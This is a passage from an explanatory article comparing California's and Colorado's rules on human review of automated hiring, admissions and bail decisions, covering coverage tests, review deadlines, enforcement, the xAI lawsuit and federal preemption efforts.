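California's rules apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

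- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules also leave out many smaller companies. A business has to comply if its annual revenue exceeds roughly $28 million, it processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or it makes more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's act has no size threshold for employers.

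Suppose a large company receives 200 applications for a job, and its software gives each one a score out of 100. A trained recruiter reads every résumé alongside the score and can advance any applicant. She usually relies on the résumé, but when two applicants look equally good, she chooses the one with the higher score.

California's rules don't cover this process because the recruiter is involved enough in it, so the applicants she rejects have no right under those rules to opt out or appeal. In Colorado, applicants who lost the close comparisons can ask for a review because the score changed their result. The table shows how the two states would probably treat this and other ways of using software, assuming the company is large enough for California's rules to apply.

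| How the company handles the application | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects it and nobody reads it | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter confirms the rejection without reading the file | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter weighs the résumé and the score, and the score settles close cases | Not covered | Covered |
| A recruiter sees the score but decides independently on the whole file | Not covered | Covered unless the employer rebuts the presumption |
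| Software only summarises the résumé, and a recruiter decides | Not covered | Probably not covered |

California's test depends on what the recruiter did, while Colorado's also depends on whether the software affected the result. So a recruiter can meet every part of California's test and still copy the software's bias. Participants in the Washington experiment copied the AI's bias even with the résumés in front of them. If trained recruiters did the same at work, California's rules might not apply to them.

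Colorado's broader test creates paperwork even where the software did little harm. An employer whose recruiters read every file carefully has to prove that they do, or send notices to people who have already had a proper human decision.

### What a Colorado reviewer has to do

Someone who gets an adverse decision that software materially influenced can ask the employer for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must be trained to conduct the review. The act also requires the reviewer to consider the available, relevant primary evidence and not to default to the software's output.

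The reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the factors that mattered most. To make this possible, vendors must give employers documentation of the software's known limitations and instructions for human review. They don't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets.

These requirements are better than simply requiring a human in the loop. Primary evidence would normally include the résumé itself, so an AI summary would not be enough. But the act's definition doesn't set a minimum time for the review, and the act doesn't require employers to test whether their reviewers catch mistakes. For most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, having authority and access to the facts did not make their review effective.

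Under the adopted rules, AI also "may not assist" in the review, so an employer cannot use a second program to confirm the first one's result. The reviewer may still see the original score, because the act requires access to information about how the software produced it.

### Up to 75 days for an answer

The act and the rules set the following deadlines, as Staney describes them.

| What the employer must do | Deadline |
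|---|---|
| Explain the decision and the software's role in it | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Confirm that it has received a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the review | 45 days |

Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on March 1 and sends the explanation on March 31. She asks for a review the same day, and the employer takes the full 45 days. She gets her answer on May 15, which is 75 days after the rejection. By then somebody else may have started the job, and the act doesn't require the employer to create another job.

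The explanation must describe the software's role in plain language and tell the applicant how to find out its name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. It must also explain her rights. This at least solves one problem with review on request, that applicants often don't know software was involved.

Applicants can also have factual errors corrected, such as wrong employment dates, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant whose data are accurate has to rely on the human review.

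### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Employers have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. The adopted rules set out when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). This limit could determine how much the right helps applicants, because an employer that rejects thousands of applications unread can also expect the most requests for review.

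In the hiring example, reviewing the files of the 870 people who ask would take one person about two weeks. That seems reasonable for an employer that can attract 10,000 applicants. If clear notices doubled the number of requests, the work would take 145 hours, or nearly a month. The employer might then say it could not afford the reviews, even though its decision to reject people automatically created the need for them.

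A review may still be useful after the employer has filled the job, because the applicant may want to apply there again and a successful review could reveal a fault in the filter that affects other people. An employer might also argue that a review is pointless by then, but if a regulator accepted that argument too readily, the right would be of little use in hiring, where vacancies often close before the deadlines run out.

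### Opting out or appealing in California

When California's rules apply, a business generally must either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal it to a human. The business chooses which to offer. An appeal works much like Colorado's review, and the person who handles it must have the authority to overturn the decision.

An applicant who opts out gets a decision through an alternative process without first having to be rejected. The business must tell her about the right to opt out before or when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must also explain how the alternative works and state that the business may not retaliate against people who use their rights.

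Opting out comes closer to prior review, but applicants have to choose without knowing how the software would treat them. Someone with an unusual career might sensibly prefer a person, while an applicant whose career looks ordinary might accept the software and be rejected because it misread a date. Applicants can wait for the result before deciding whether to appeal, although the job may be filled by the time they win.

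There is a large exception for hiring and admissions. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A company that meets these conditions could let software reject applicants without human review, but it would still have to give notice and explain the decision.

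The exception resembles Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated machine decision. It is just as hard for an employer to show that its tool works, because the employer sees job performance only for the people it hired (the "selective labels" problem).

Many screens may not qualify for the exception. A tool trained to predict which applicants a recruiter would have interviewed doesn't directly assess their ability to do the job, and neither does a filter for employment gaps. The condition about discrimination also raises the question whether to pool a tool's results or count them job by job, a choice that made a great difference for pymetrics.

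### Proposals for review before a decision

New York's bill A9601 would require human review before a hiring decision is made. The rules in Colorado and California leave applicants to request a review afterwards, when the job may already be filled.

California's SB 947 deals with firing and discipline but not hiring, so it doesn't help applicants rejected by screening software. Reviewing a dismissal is easier in some ways than reviewing a rejected application, because an employer knows a great deal about its employees and normally has far fewer cases to consider.

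New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates, but not human review. Enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city had found only one among the same companies.

### Rejected students and Colorado's student-records route

Colorado's act covers enrolment in education, so an essay score that affects an admission decision can give an applicant the right to a review. But the act lets universities meet this duty through their existing procedures for inspecting and correcting student records, along with any appeal process they have. They must also offer a reasonable way to ask for corrections and, where the act requires it, reconsideration.

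These procedures come from FERPA, a federal student-records law that protects people who have attended the institution. A rejected applicant normally has no rights under it. For example, the two UNC students who used FERPA to see their essay scores had already been admitted.

Colorado's act requires the university's procedure to be open to a "parent, guardian, or eligible student". A university could argue that a rejected applicant is none of these. The attorney general could reply that a law about enrolment decisions makes little sense if it leaves out the people universities reject. The attorney general has the better argument, but the wording gives universities room to offer rejected applicants very little.

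Even an applicant who could use these procedures might not get a new decision, because the procedures exist mainly to correct inaccurate records, such as a wrong grade on a transcript. An applicant whose essay received an unfairly low score needs someone to read it again, so the duty to offer reconsideration matters much more than the right to correct the file.

California's rules help applicants even less, because the state's privacy law covers only for-profit businesses, not public universities or private nonprofit ones such as Caltech. The rules would not cover Caltech's chatbot interviews even if faculty stopped reviewing them. A for-profit college could be covered, but it might qualify for the exception for tools that assess ability.

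### Bail remains a matter for judges

Colorado's act lists seven areas, and bail is not among them. A decision to jail someone hardly fits the listed area of "essential government services and public benefits". The act also places its duties on people doing business in the state, a phrase that doesn't naturally describe a criminal court. California's rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover bail decisions by courts either.

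The judge's role and the constitutional right to due process protect a defendant. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld the detention of dangerous federal defendants before trial, partly because the federal law provided a hearing with a lawyer, a demanding standard of proof and written reasons from the judge. These safeguards are much stronger than the right to ask an employer to reconsider a decision.

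State bail decisions can be far less thorough, as they were in Utah and the mid-Atlantic city. Neither *State v. Loomis* nor the new state laws require courts to check whether judges make good use of their freedom to disagree with a risk score.

Copying Colorado's right to human review would do little to improve a state's bail decisions, because a judge already decides every case. Requiring courts to track judges' overrides would probably help more.

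### Who can enforce Colorado's act

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's rules on notice and review, so a rejected applicant cannot sue an employer under the act for ignoring a request for review. Before going to court, the attorney general must usually give the employer 60 days to correct the violation, if it can be corrected. This requirement does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030.

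The state will have little staff time to check on employers. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That amounts to two days a week to cover all the employers, lenders, landlords and universities subject to the act.

Employers must keep records of their compliance for three years, but the act doesn't make them count results by race or sex. A disparity like those in the pymetrics data could therefore go unnoticed even if an employer answered every request for review on time.

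Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. Under the act, courts should divide fault between the employer and the developer according to each one's share of the blame. The act also cancels contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, as long as the employer used the software as the developer intended. This is useful for claims like *Mobley v. Workday*, because a vendor cannot simply pass its liability to the employers that buy its product. An employer cannot defend itself by showing that it followed the act's rules on notice and review.

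### The order suspending enforcement

A court order has put enforcement of Colorado's original AI act, which prohibited algorithmic discrimination, on hold. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes xAI's claim that developers would have to redesign their models' outputs to match viewpoints the state preferred. The company said this would violate its right to free speech and other constitutional protections.

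The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed with both to request a pause, which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted on April 27. Under his order, the state cannot investigate or penalise alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). At that point xAI had not yet requested one.

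Colorado replaced the original act less than three weeks later, so it is unclear how far the order protects companies under the new one. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes Weiser's statement in the joint motion that he did not intend to enforce the original act or any replacement until he had finished making rules. Baker McKenzie describes a longer pause, which lasts until the state has made rules for either the original act or a successor and the court has also ruled on the injunction. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* mentions only an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI.

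Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement of the new act, too, was on hold in October. Staney reported the same on December 3, adding that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

The order gave xAI 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or legislation to request an injunction or amend its complaint, according to HR Dive (2026). Counting from the adoption of the rules on November 19, that period ends on December 17. xAI may need new arguments, because the replacement act drops the ban on algorithmic discrimination that the company objected to, and a duty to let a person reconsider a rejection doesn't obviously force a developer to change what its model produces.

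If the suspension continues into 2027, an employer that ignores a request for review in January will be breaking the law but probably won't face a penalty. Enforcement may be light even after the suspension ends. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's department said in October that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the rules.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

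The Justice Department's intervention was part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly overriding such laws. The Colorado case appears to be the first since the order in which the federal government tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

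The Justice Department argued that Colorado's original act unconstitutionally required AI systems to "incorporate discriminatory ideology", Baker McKenzie reports. In July 2026, the administration made another proposal aimed at state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it.

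An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by passing a conflicting federal law, and a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution. The federal campaign has helped delay enforcement in Colorado, but both states' rules are still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The objections about ideology also don't apply well to the new rules, since employers who must offer human review still decide whom to hire.
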